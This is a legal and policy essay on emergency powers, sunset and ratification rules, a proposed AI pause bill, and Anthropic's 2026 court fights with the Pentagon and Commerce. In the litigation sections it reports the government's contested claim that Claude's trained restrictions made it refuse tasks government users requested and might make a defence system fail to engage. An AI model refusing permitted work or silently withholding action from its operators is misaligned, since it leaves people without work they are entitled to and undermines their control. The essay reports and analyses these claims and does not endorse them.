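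Under the original rule, a president needed at least half of the votes in one chamber to keep an emergency in force when others in Congress wanted to end it. Now 34 of the 100 senators are enough, because Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, with 59 senators in favour. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Congress has ended only one emergency on the Brennan Center's list, the one over COVID-19. President Biden signed the resolution ending it in April 2023, when he already planned to end the emergency a month later.

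Besides fear of blame, convenience may explain why Congress leaves old emergencies alone. Most of them provide the legal basis for sanctions on foreigners. Lawfare's *The National Emergency Under Executive Order 13224 Moves into Year 16* notes that Congress never passed a general statute on anti-terrorism sanctions, so the Treasury has to rely on the emergency. Inertia may explain other cases better. In 2014 President Obama ended the substantive provisions of the order that first declared an emergency over Iraq, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency, most recently in May 2026.

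Presidents have ended some emergencies, including those over South Africa in 1991, Liberia in 2015 and Burma in 2016. Each concerned a particular government or conflict, so presidents could judge whether the original reason for it had gone. The emergencies over weapons proliferation (1994), drug trafficking (1995), terrorism (2001) and malicious hacking (2015) have no clear end point, and all four are still in force. An emergency over the dangers of advanced AI would also lack a clear end point, whereas an order about one fault in one model would have one.

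A president can also use an old emergency for a new purpose without declaring another. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the emergency already declared over hacking, as part of a plan to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

A long emergency matters more if emergencies do wider damage. Two groups of cross-national studies offer evidence on whether they do, although in both it is hard to separate cause from effect.

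About nine in ten constitutions include an emergency constitution, the provisions that set out who may declare an emergency and what powers follow. In a 2018 working paper, *You Don't Always Get What You'd Expect*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored constitutions by how much they favour the executive in an emergency. They compared the scores with deaths in natural disasters, allowing for each disaster's intensity. They found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages, and that basic rights were harmed more where it was easier to declare an emergency. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

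Other explanations are hard to rule out, because countries do not receive their constitutions at random. A country with a weak administration or a history of unrest might both write strong emergency powers into its constitution and have poor rescue services. The study therefore gives little support to the claim that strong emergency powers save lives, but it does not show that weakening them would save lives.

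In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democratic quality was 59 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if the chance of decline in an ordinary year were 5 per cent, it would be about 8 per cent in an emergency, and most emergencies would still pass without a decline. They raised their estimate to 75 per cent in a version published the next year, so the exact figure is uncertain.

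The finding has at least three possible explanations. Emergency powers may help a leader dismantle democratic checks. A leader who already plans to do so may be more likely to declare an emergency. Or the war or economic collapse behind the emergency may damage democracy whether or not the government declares one. Turkey's emergency of 2016 to 2018 followed a failed coup in a country whose democracy was already in decline, so all three could apply at once. Lührmann and Rooney call emergencies a "potential symptom" of democratic decline that may also speed it up.

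*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, gives some reason to doubt the first story. It considers three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy, and tentatively concludes that emergency powers matter less than the growth of a repressive state apparatus or populist politics.

Counting declarations also misses governments that use emergency powers without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes presidential orders in India that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A study of declarations may count such a country as a democracy that declined without an emergency, which would make emergencies look less harmful than they are. Because these studies count only declared emergencies, they also provide little evidence about the likely effects of an agency's letter to one company.

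Neither group of studies tests whether time limits help. *Emergency powers in democratic states* (Rooney, 2019) catalogues the formal emergency rules of all democracies from 1800 to 2012. A researcher might be able to find out by using this catalogue to compare how long emergencies lasted under different rules, though countries that adopt strict limits may also differ in other ways.

### Expiry dates

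The simplest remedy is a sunset clause. How much it shortens a power's life depends on the length of each period and the chance of renewal at the end of it. The power certainly lasts for one period. If the chance of renewal is *r*, it lasts for a second period with probability *r*, a third with probability *r*², and so on. The sum 1 + *r* + *r*² + … equals 1/(1 − *r*), so:

expected life = length of one period ÷ (1 − chance of renewal)

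A power that comes up for renewal every year, with a 95 per cent chance of being renewed each time, lasts 20 years on average (1 ÷ 0.05). One that needs a vote every 60 days, with a 60 per cent chance each time, lasts 150 days on average (60 ÷ 0.4).

The figure of 95 per cent is close to the American record. The emergencies on the Brennan Center's list have run for a combined total of roughly 860 years, and about 40 of them have ended, or one for every 21 or 22 years. Some of those endings merged one emergency into another, so the true average lifetime is probably longer. Presidents declared about seven emergencies in each four-year term between 1981 and early 2025, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review. At that rate, an average life of 20 years would eventually leave about 35 in force at any time. Trump declared nine in the first eight months of his second term,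 according to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025), so the total could grow even if renewal became less automatic.

Shortening the period between renewals and lowering the chance of renewal both reduce how long a power can be expected to last. Votes every 60 days with a 95 per cent chance of renewal would give an expected life of 1,200 days, a little over three years. Annual votes with a 60 per cent chance would give two and a half years. But the formula treats the length of the period and the chance of renewal as independent, and frequent votes may become routine. If the chance of renewal in the 60-day votes rose to 99 per cent, the expected life would be more than 16 years. The secret court that approved the NSA's collection of telephone records renewed its orders about every 90 days for years.

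Sunset clauses have a mixed record. After bombs killed 21 people in two Birmingham pubs in November 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days. Its powers were to last six months, but Parliament renewed and re-enacted them in various forms for a quarter of a century, until a permanent law replaced them. By contrast, most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 expired on schedule after two years.

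Sixteen provisions of the USA Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two, including section 215, the basis for the telephone records programme. Those two lapsed in March 2020, although the government could still use them for investigations already under way.

Section 215 also suggests that an expiry date is useful when legislators know how the power is being used. Its expiry date forced votes in 2010, 2011 and 2015, but members of Congress did not know enough to end bulk collection until 2015, when the programme was public.

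Some critics think sunset clauses do harm, because legislators pass harsher laws when they can tell themselves the laws are temporary. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, replies that the critics mistake a correlation for a cause, because an attack could by itself produce both a harsh law and a sunset clause. Lauenroth also argues that making Congress reconsider the balance between security and liberty is worth the risk. The French measures of 2017 are consistent with the critics' worry, since a temporary law made permanent ones easier to accept, but nobody knows whether parliament would have rejected a permanent law at the outset.

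Officials may also get around an expiry date by using another law. Congress repeatedly let the old export control statute expire, and presidents kept its rules in force by declaring national emergencies in 1983, 1984, 1990, 1994 and 2001. An earlier version of the regulations that Lutnick used against Anthropic stayed in force this way for most of the 17 years before Congress passed a permanent statute in 2018. Even after that, Trump renewed the 2001 emergency in August 2025.

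### Lapse without a vote

Under a ratification rule, an emergency measure ends unless the legislature votes for it within a short time. The Cato Institute suggests 14 days for a governor's declaration of an AI emergency. Earlier bills in Congress would have ended a president's declaration after 30 days without congressional approval. The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now* lists supporters from the socialist senator Bernie Sanders to the conservative Mike Lee. In November 2026, the law professor Ilya Somin and the legal scholar Joshua Braver again called for short expiry periods and congressional approval, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

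Since *Chadha*, Congress can end an emergency only by passing a resolution that the president can veto, and 34 senators are enough to sustain his veto. If emergencies instead expired unless Congress ratified them, the president would need a majority in both chambers to continue one.

A 14-day rule would have changed the bargaining in June 2026. Lutnick's order would have lapsed on 26 June, the day he partly eased it and four days before Anthropic published its commitments, so the company could have waited for it to lapse. But the rule would have to cover orders to individual companies as well as emergency declarations, because Lutnick never declared an emergency.

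The main objection to a ratification rule is that a legislature may fail to act for reasons unrelated to the emergency. The Defense Production Act lapsed in October 2025, although Congress had not decided that the country could do without it. The rule needs to guarantee a vote before the deadline, so that a committee chairman or an unrelated budget dispute cannot block it.

A firm time limit applied when Trump took control of the Washington, D.C., police in August 2025. The law he used allows this for 30 days unless Congress extends it. As the deadline approached, he said he would declare a national emergency to keep control if Congress did not act. Goitein points out that such a declaration unlocks 137 powers, none of which concerns the city's police. Congress did not extend the period, and his formal control ended in September. The National Guard troops he had sent under other powers stayed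 in the city.

Several American states adopted similar limits after the pandemic. Michigan already had two emergency laws. A 1976 law required the legislature's approval to extend an emergency beyond 28 days, while a 1945 law had no time limit. When legislators refused to extend the emergency in April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on the 1945 law. The state's supreme court struck that law down in October.

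Until 2021, Pennsylvania's governor could renew an emergency declaration every 90 days on his own. Voters then approved a constitutional amendment that ends a declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The amendment also lets the legislature end a declaration early without the governor's signature, which *Chadha* prevents Congress from doing. Kentucky's legislature set a 30-day limit the same year, and the state's supreme court let the law take effect over the governor's objections. Ohio set a 90-day limit and allowed legislators to end an emergency after 30 days. The Cato Institute considers these reforms needlessly partisan because they came after governors had already used the powers.

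It is too early to say how the new rules would work in another pandemic, but Pennsylvania's emergency over opioid overdoses gives some indication. The governor declared it in January 2018 and renewed it every 90 days for more than three years. In August 2021, when an extension first required the legislature's approval, the legislature declined and the emergency ended. Supporters of the amendment could say it ended an emergency that had become routine, while critics could say it removed a useful tool during an epidemic that was still killing thousands of people a year.

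### Fresh evidence at each renewal

A renewal vote is a weak check if legislators see only the original justification. The Cato Institute therefore wants each renewal to require both new evidence and a new vote. The notices for the energy and terrorism emergencies would not meet that standard. A stricter rule could require the executive to report what has happened since the last renewal, how officials have used the power, and why ordinary law would not be enough.

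This would be particularly useful for frontier AI, because restricting one model prevents much less harm once rival models match it. Officials seeking a renewal should therefore have to repeat the test and include the best models then publicly available.

A rule requiring fresh evidence also counters the asymmetry of blame. An official who must publish the burdens a power imposes will feel more of them, and a legislator who has read the report can cite it if something later goes wrong. But a restriction that has prevented every attack can look unnecessary, because there are no recent attacks to report. The rule should therefore accept other evidence, such as test results or failed attempts, so that it does not penalise the measures that work best.

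### Rising majorities

Under Ackerman's proposed emergency regime, the executive could act alone for the first week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two-month extension would require a 60 per cent majority, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent.

Suppose a chamber of 100 members first votes on day 7, each approval lasts 60 days, and no member changes sides. The table shows what happens to a measure with 58 supporters and to one with 65.

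| Day | Votes needed | With 58 supporters | With 65 supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51 | Continues | Continues |
| 67 | 60 | Ends | Continues |
| 127 | 70 | Ended | Ends |
| 187 and every 60 days after | 80 | Ended | Ended |

The first measure expires after a little over two months and the second after a little over four. Under a simple majority rule, both would continue for as long as their supporters stayed united. Under the supermajority rule, only a measure with at least 80 supporters could last indefinitely, so the governing party would nearly always need the opposition's consent. The supermajority rule therefore protects better than ordinary ratification against a president whose party controls the legislature.

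It also lets 21 members end a measure that the other 79 consider essential. Ackerman answers that an emergency gives the legislature time to pass ordinary laws, which need only a simple majority. That answer is sound if the ordinary law is a considered response to the danger, but a majority can also use one to keep the emergency measures, as happened in France.

Two other loopholes need closing. A president could let one emergency end and declare another on the same facts, starting again at 51 votes. Obama did something similar for an innocent purpose in 2012, when he declared a new emergency to protect Russian assets connected with a uranium agreement. The old emergency covering the same property expired a year later. The rule should treat a new declaration based on substantially the same facts as a renewal. Congress could also repeal the rule by a simple majority if it were only a statute,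 so Ackerman would ideally put it in a constitution. A clause in a bill such as the AI Kill Switch Act would be much weaker, although repealing it would at least require an open vote.

### A pause that ends on an event

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI. The pause has no end date. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would last until a new federal regulator is "up and running" and has set rules and procedures for reviewing models.

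According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House bill (H.R. 10538) generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Read literally, this ban might stop a company from retraining a model to fix a dangerous weakness. The pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required rules.

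A pause that ends when rules are in place would be an unusual temporary measure, but it makes sense if the danger comes from building powerful systems without rules. A fixed end date might arrive before the regulator was ready, and it would give companies a reason to delay the rules until then.

But other people control whether the event happens. Congress has to provide money, the Senate has to confirm a secretary, and the department has to hire specialists whom AI companies pay very well. Any of these could take years, and few agencies are ever fully staffed. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, lacked a quorum from January 2017 and could not decide cases for more than five years. Similar vacancies would extend the pause without a vote. Fear of blame would add to the delay, because the official who declared the department ready would be held responsible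 for whatever followed. An administration that disliked the pause could instead end it early by issuing minimal rules.

Combining an event with a date would reduce both risks. A clause could read:

> The pause ends when the required rules take effect or after 18 months, whichever comes first. Congress may extend it for six months at a time by a recorded vote on a published report of what remains to be done.

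This version ties the end of the pause to the rules, which outsiders can read, rather than to staffing, which they would find hard to judge. A court or an independent panel could check whether the rules covered everything the Act required. People who believe superintelligence could kill everyone will object that 18 months is arbitrary and that Congress might fail to extend the pause in time. Under the original wording, a failure to act would instead keep the pause in force, and the pause's supporters may well consider that the safer mistake.

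The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Since then Democrats have won both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the party to take up both the pause and the ban the day it takes control. Trump could still veto them.

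## What courts can and cannot check

A company that asks a judge to stop an emergency measure must show that the measure harmed it, that the law allows a court to review the measure, and that the judge can see enough evidence to do so. It must then overcome the deference that judges give the executive on national security, and win before the measure ends. Anthropic's litigation against the Pentagon is the fullest test of these requirements for an AI developer so far. In August and September 2026, it produced opposite rulings on largely the same facts.

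### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

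In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and the use of Americans' data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with Americans' data. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Officials replied that no supplier should have a veto over military operations.

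On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

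On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two procurement statutes. Anthropic challenged both on 9 March, in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: designation blocked | 8 April: designation left in force |
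| Final ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Permanent injunction | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

### Standing

A plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Anthropic had standing because the orders named it. The company estimated that the orders would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and over a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm.

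Customers have a harder time showing that the government caused their loss. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June export order. The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, so the government could argue that Anthropic caused the loss by switching the models off for everyone. American courts accept an injury that results from someone else's choice if that choice was predictable. Anthropic's choice probably was, since Lutnick reportedly told Amodei that the order was meant to take the model offline.

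People who suspect that a secret measure affects them may never get a court to review it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law by five votes to four because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was monitoring them. Informal pressure causes a similar problem. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court turned away social media users who said officials had pushed platforms to remove their posts, because they could not trace particular removals to particular officials. A company that receives an informal request can trace it to an official, but will struggle to prove coercion if it has publicly called its cooperation voluntary.

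### Whether the law allows review

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under section 4713, as that court's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains. Section 3252 contains no such rule, so Anthropic could use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge its section 3252 designation in its home district. Neither court could set aside the designation under review in the other, so Anthropic had to win both cases to remove both designations.

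The Export Control Reform Act rules out much more court review, because it exempts decisions from the sections of the Administrative Procedure Act that let a judge overturn them as arbitrary or contrary to law. Apart from constitutional claims, a company can argue only that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely outside its powers. Courts rarely accept this argument, which the Supreme Court compared in 2025 to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. The Chinese textile company Changji Esquel made such a claim against an export restriction, and in 2022 the D.C. Circuit held that the claim was unlikely to succeed.

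Anthropic's California case shows how much a company loses without the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic used the Act to argue that its designation did not fit the statute, that Hegseth had skipped required steps and that his reasons were a pretext, and it won on all three points. It lost its *ultra vires* claim, which was that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing. If Commerce had treated the company just as badly through an "is informed" letter, Anthropic could have brought only constitutional and *ultra vires* claims.

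Even so, courts can hold the government to the limits of an emergency power. The leading precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger the troops. The steel companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947.

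Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown* became more influential than the majority's. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act conflicts with what Congress wants. A judge can apply this test by comparing what the president did with what Congress allowed, without deciding how serious the emergency is.

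The Supreme Court did much the same in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from most of the world. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" importation but does not mention tariffs. The Court held, six to three, that the Act does not authorise them.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about the reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, because Congress had not clearly granted such a vast power. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the Act was enough to decide the case. In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that tariffs are a traditional way of regulating imports and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.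 The Court did not decide whether either emergency was real.

The case also shows that a suit can be dismissed because it was filed in the wrong court. Learning Resources, the toy company that gave the case its name, sued in an ordinary district court. The Supreme Court held that only the Court of International Trade could hear such a claim, ordered the company's suit dismissed, and decided the question in a parallel case brought by other importers.

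The tariff ruling would help an AI developer most if the government claimed a power that the statute never mentions, such as a power under IEEPA to tax a model's foreign users. It would help less if the dispute were over whether a broad word in the statute covers the developer's conduct. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) cited the tariff ruling, but the D.C. Circuit still read "manipulate" in section 4713 broadly enough to cover how Anthropic trains Claude.

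### Secrecy

Anthropic learned why the Pentagon considered it a risk only after it sued, when the government publicly filed its whole record. The government's entire reasoning was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei. Judge Lin could compare the memorandum with other evidence. On 2 March Michael had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

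The government often discloses much less. It can show classified evidence to the judge alone, and it can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case, which sometimes ends the case. But under D.C. Circuit precedent, before the government labels an organisation a security threat, it must normally disclose the unclassified evidence and let the organisation reply, unless it can show a particular need for urgency. In August 2026 the court applied this rule in favour of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The court sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left the listing in place.

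Unclassified evidence might not have been enough to judge the June export order. To decide how much the reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would help an attacker, a judge would have needed Amazon's unpublished report, the government's evaluation and probably an expert to explain them.

### Deference

American courts decide for themselves what a statute means, and since 2024 they have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous one. But they still give weight to the executive's predictions about security. In Anthropic's two cases, the judges disagreed about how much the Pentagon had to show before its predictions deserved that weight.

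The government had a serious case. Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude, nobody can fully inspect how a model reaches its answers, and a future version could contain limits that tests miss. A military commander should not have to discover such a limit in combat. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. An Anthropic executive later questioned how Claude had been used in a military operation. The government argued that these events had destroyed its trust and that it did not have to wait for sabotage before acting. It also denied punishing Anthropic for its speech, arguing that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused a contract term.

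Lin accepted that the government deserved deference but found almost no evidence for its prediction. The Pentagon had dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch off or change Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tested each new version first. Amodei had also confirmed before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about. Lin therefore ruled for the company on most of its claims:

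- On free speech, she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The restrictions had been in place for two years without causing concern, and Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation.
- On due process, she held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply beforehand, because the government had shown no urgency.
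- On the statute, she held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work, and had relied on a risk assessment from the wrong office.
- On Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with Anthropic, the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

The government won on the *ultra vires* claim. It also won on every claim against a few agencies, such as the Social Security Administration, that had done nothing to carry out Trump's order. Five other agencies, including the Commerce Department and NASA, won on one statutory claim because they had taken only interim steps.

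In September the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the different wording of section 4713. That section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority did not think manipulation required a bad motive, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough.

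Katsas wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

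The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to penalise an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security. Her objection has force because developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. If any trained refusal can count as manipulation, the statute does little to distinguish dangerous suppliers from those that merely refuse the government's demands.

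The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains why the two courts could reach opposite results on the statutes, but not why they disagreed about the Constitution. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic's speech, whereas Katsas thought it had responded to the company's refusal of an essential contract term. Lin required a hearing before the designation, and Katsas accepted one afterwards. Some of the difference arose because Lin was also reviewing Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' private business with Anthropic, which were much harder to justify than an exclusion from Pentagon work. But she held the formal section 3252 designation unlawful as well.

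The judges also treated the Pentagon's procedural mistakes differently. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's petition for rehearing quotes the majority as calling the mistakes harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin had rejected a similar argument because Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. Under the majority's approach, the more firmly an official has made up his mind in advance, the easier it is for the government to show that skipping the hearing made no difference.

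### Interim relief

A court can suspend a measure while it considers the case. In deciding whether to do so, it weighs the challenger's chance of winning, the harm to each side in the meantime, and the public interest. On 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, Judge Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and she left it free to change suppliers lawfully.

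On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The court weighed this against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained vital AI technology during a war. MeriTalk explained at the time that, under the two rulings, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere.

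The D.C. Circuit had good reason to be cautious about supervising purchases in wartime. But it left out any wider effect on speech when it described the balance. Industry groups and AI researchers had told Lin that the government's actions would discourage others from criticising it. A financial loss can also become hard to reverse while the case goes on. The D.C. Circuit agreed to hurry, but it ruled nearly seven months after the designation, after the 180 days the Pentagon had allowed for removing Anthropic's products had passed.

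In August Lin pointed out that the government had obeyed her injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it. The section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout, which weakens this evidence, because nobody observed what would have happened if both courts had suspended the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

### Mootness

A case becomes moot when the disputed measure has ended and the court can no longer give the challenger any useful remedy. Legion LegalTech dropped its suit after Lutnick lifted the June export order, so no judge decided whether a model's answer to a foreign user is an export, or whether an "is informed" letter can cover the whole world.

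The timing made this outcome likely. The June order lasted 18 days, only a day longer than Lin took to issue a preliminary injunction in a case she treated as urgent. The final judgment in that case took more than five months. A customer whose service has been restored also has little reason to keep paying lawyers. A case can continue after a measure ends if it includes a claim for compensation, but the federal government is immune from most such claims.

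American courts can still hear a dispute that has ended if it is "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenger has to show that the measure was too short for a court to finish reviewing it, and that the same challenger can reasonably expect to face it again. A measure that lasted eighteen days would easily meet the first condition, since the Supreme Court held in 2016 that even two years can be too short. The second would be easier for Anthropic to meet than for a customer, because Lutnick had warned Anthropic that the controls might return. A customer would have to show that a new order was likely and that the customer would lose access again.

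Under a related rule, a case continues even after the government itself stops the conduct, unless the government makes it absolutely clear that the conduct will not recur. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let a man continue his suit after the FBI had taken him off the no-fly list. The government had promised not to put him back on the list based on the information it then had, but the Court held that this was not enough. Lutnick promised less, so Anthropic could probably have continued a case against the June order, but it had chosen to negotiate with Commerce instead of suing.

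The Pentagon case did not become moot, because the government kept defending what it had done. Lin noted that officials had refused to accept a binding order against repeating it.

### Compliance and appeals

In August, Lin declared the measures unlawful, set aside the section 3252 designation and said she would issue a permanent injunction. She refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. Trump was not a party to the case, so the injunction applies to the agencies that would carry out his order. The ruling in *Youngstown* was likewise against the commerce secretary, who held the mills on Truman's behalf.

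After the August judgment, the Pentagon said its designation still stood. This was legally correct, because the separate designation under section 4713 remained in force and only the D.C. Circuit could remove it. After that court upheld it, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed that the government had needed to win only once to create risks for contractors that use Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises defence contractors to keep treating the exclusion as binding.

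An injunction is also hard to enforce against informal pressure. As Lin observed, the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could carry out Hegseth's boycott by quietly passing over companies that do business with Anthropic. A company that lost a contract this way might never learn the reason. A judge also cannot make private customers come back. One Anthropic partner had already switched to a competing model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration.

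Officials can obey a ruling and still pursue the same aim under another law. On the day the Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs, Trump announced a new worldwide tariff under the Trade Act of 1974. That statute does mention import surcharges, but it limits them to 15 per cent and to 150 days unless Congress extends them, so the ruling had a real effect even though tariffs continued. Importers had already paid the unlawful tariffs for up to a year, and the Court left others to decide on refunds.

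The government appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled in Anthropic's other case. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or *en banc* (with all of its active judges). It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor.

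The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

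### Proportionality in India and Europe

Courts in many other countries test emergency measures for proportionality. American courts apply similar tests in some constitutional cases but have no general proportionality rule.

India's Supreme Court applied the test to an internet shutdown in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*. The government had cut off communications in Kashmir in August 2019, just before it revoked the region's autonomy. Bhasin, a newspaper editor, argued that her paper could not report or publish. In January 2020 the court held that the constitution protects speech and trade conducted over the internet. The government therefore could not suspend access indefinitely. It had to show that each order was proportionate, have a committee review it every seven days, and publish it so that people could challenge it.

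Although Bhasin won the legal argument, the court did not restore the internet and instead told officials to review their own orders. Slow mobile service began to return later that month, but high-speed service did not return until February 2021, a year and a half after the shutdown began. The duty to publish such orders should have made later shutdowns easier to challenge, but officials often ignored it.

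The European Court of Human Rights was stricter in *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009). After the attacks of September 2001, Britain had allowed its home secretary to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial if the government could not deport them. Britain's highest court had ruled against this policy in 2004 by eight votes to one, and the European court unanimously agreed. Both courts accepted the government's judgment that there was an emergency, but objected that it detained only foreigners when British suspects could be just as dangerous.

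The same reasoning would have exposed a weakness in the June export order, which barred Anthropic's foreign engineers, but not their American colleagues, from its models. A judge could have asked why nationality was a good measure of the danger without deciding how dangerous the models were.

Even in this case, Britain's highest court could declare the law incompatible with human rights but could not release anyone, and several suspects stayed in detention until March 2005. Parliament then replaced detention with control orders, which restricted where suspects could go and whom they could meet. These were milder, but the government had responded to a ruling about discrimination partly by extending its powers to British citizens as well.

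### Which defects courts catch

Judges are good at finding bad reasons when they can compare what officials said at different times. Lin needed no technical expertise to see that Hegseth announced his conclusion before receiving the supporting memorandum. She could also see that he had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential, days before calling its maker a threat. A more careful administration would leave less evidence of this kind by building its case before announcing a conclusion, writing a neutral memorandum and not expressing anger on social media.

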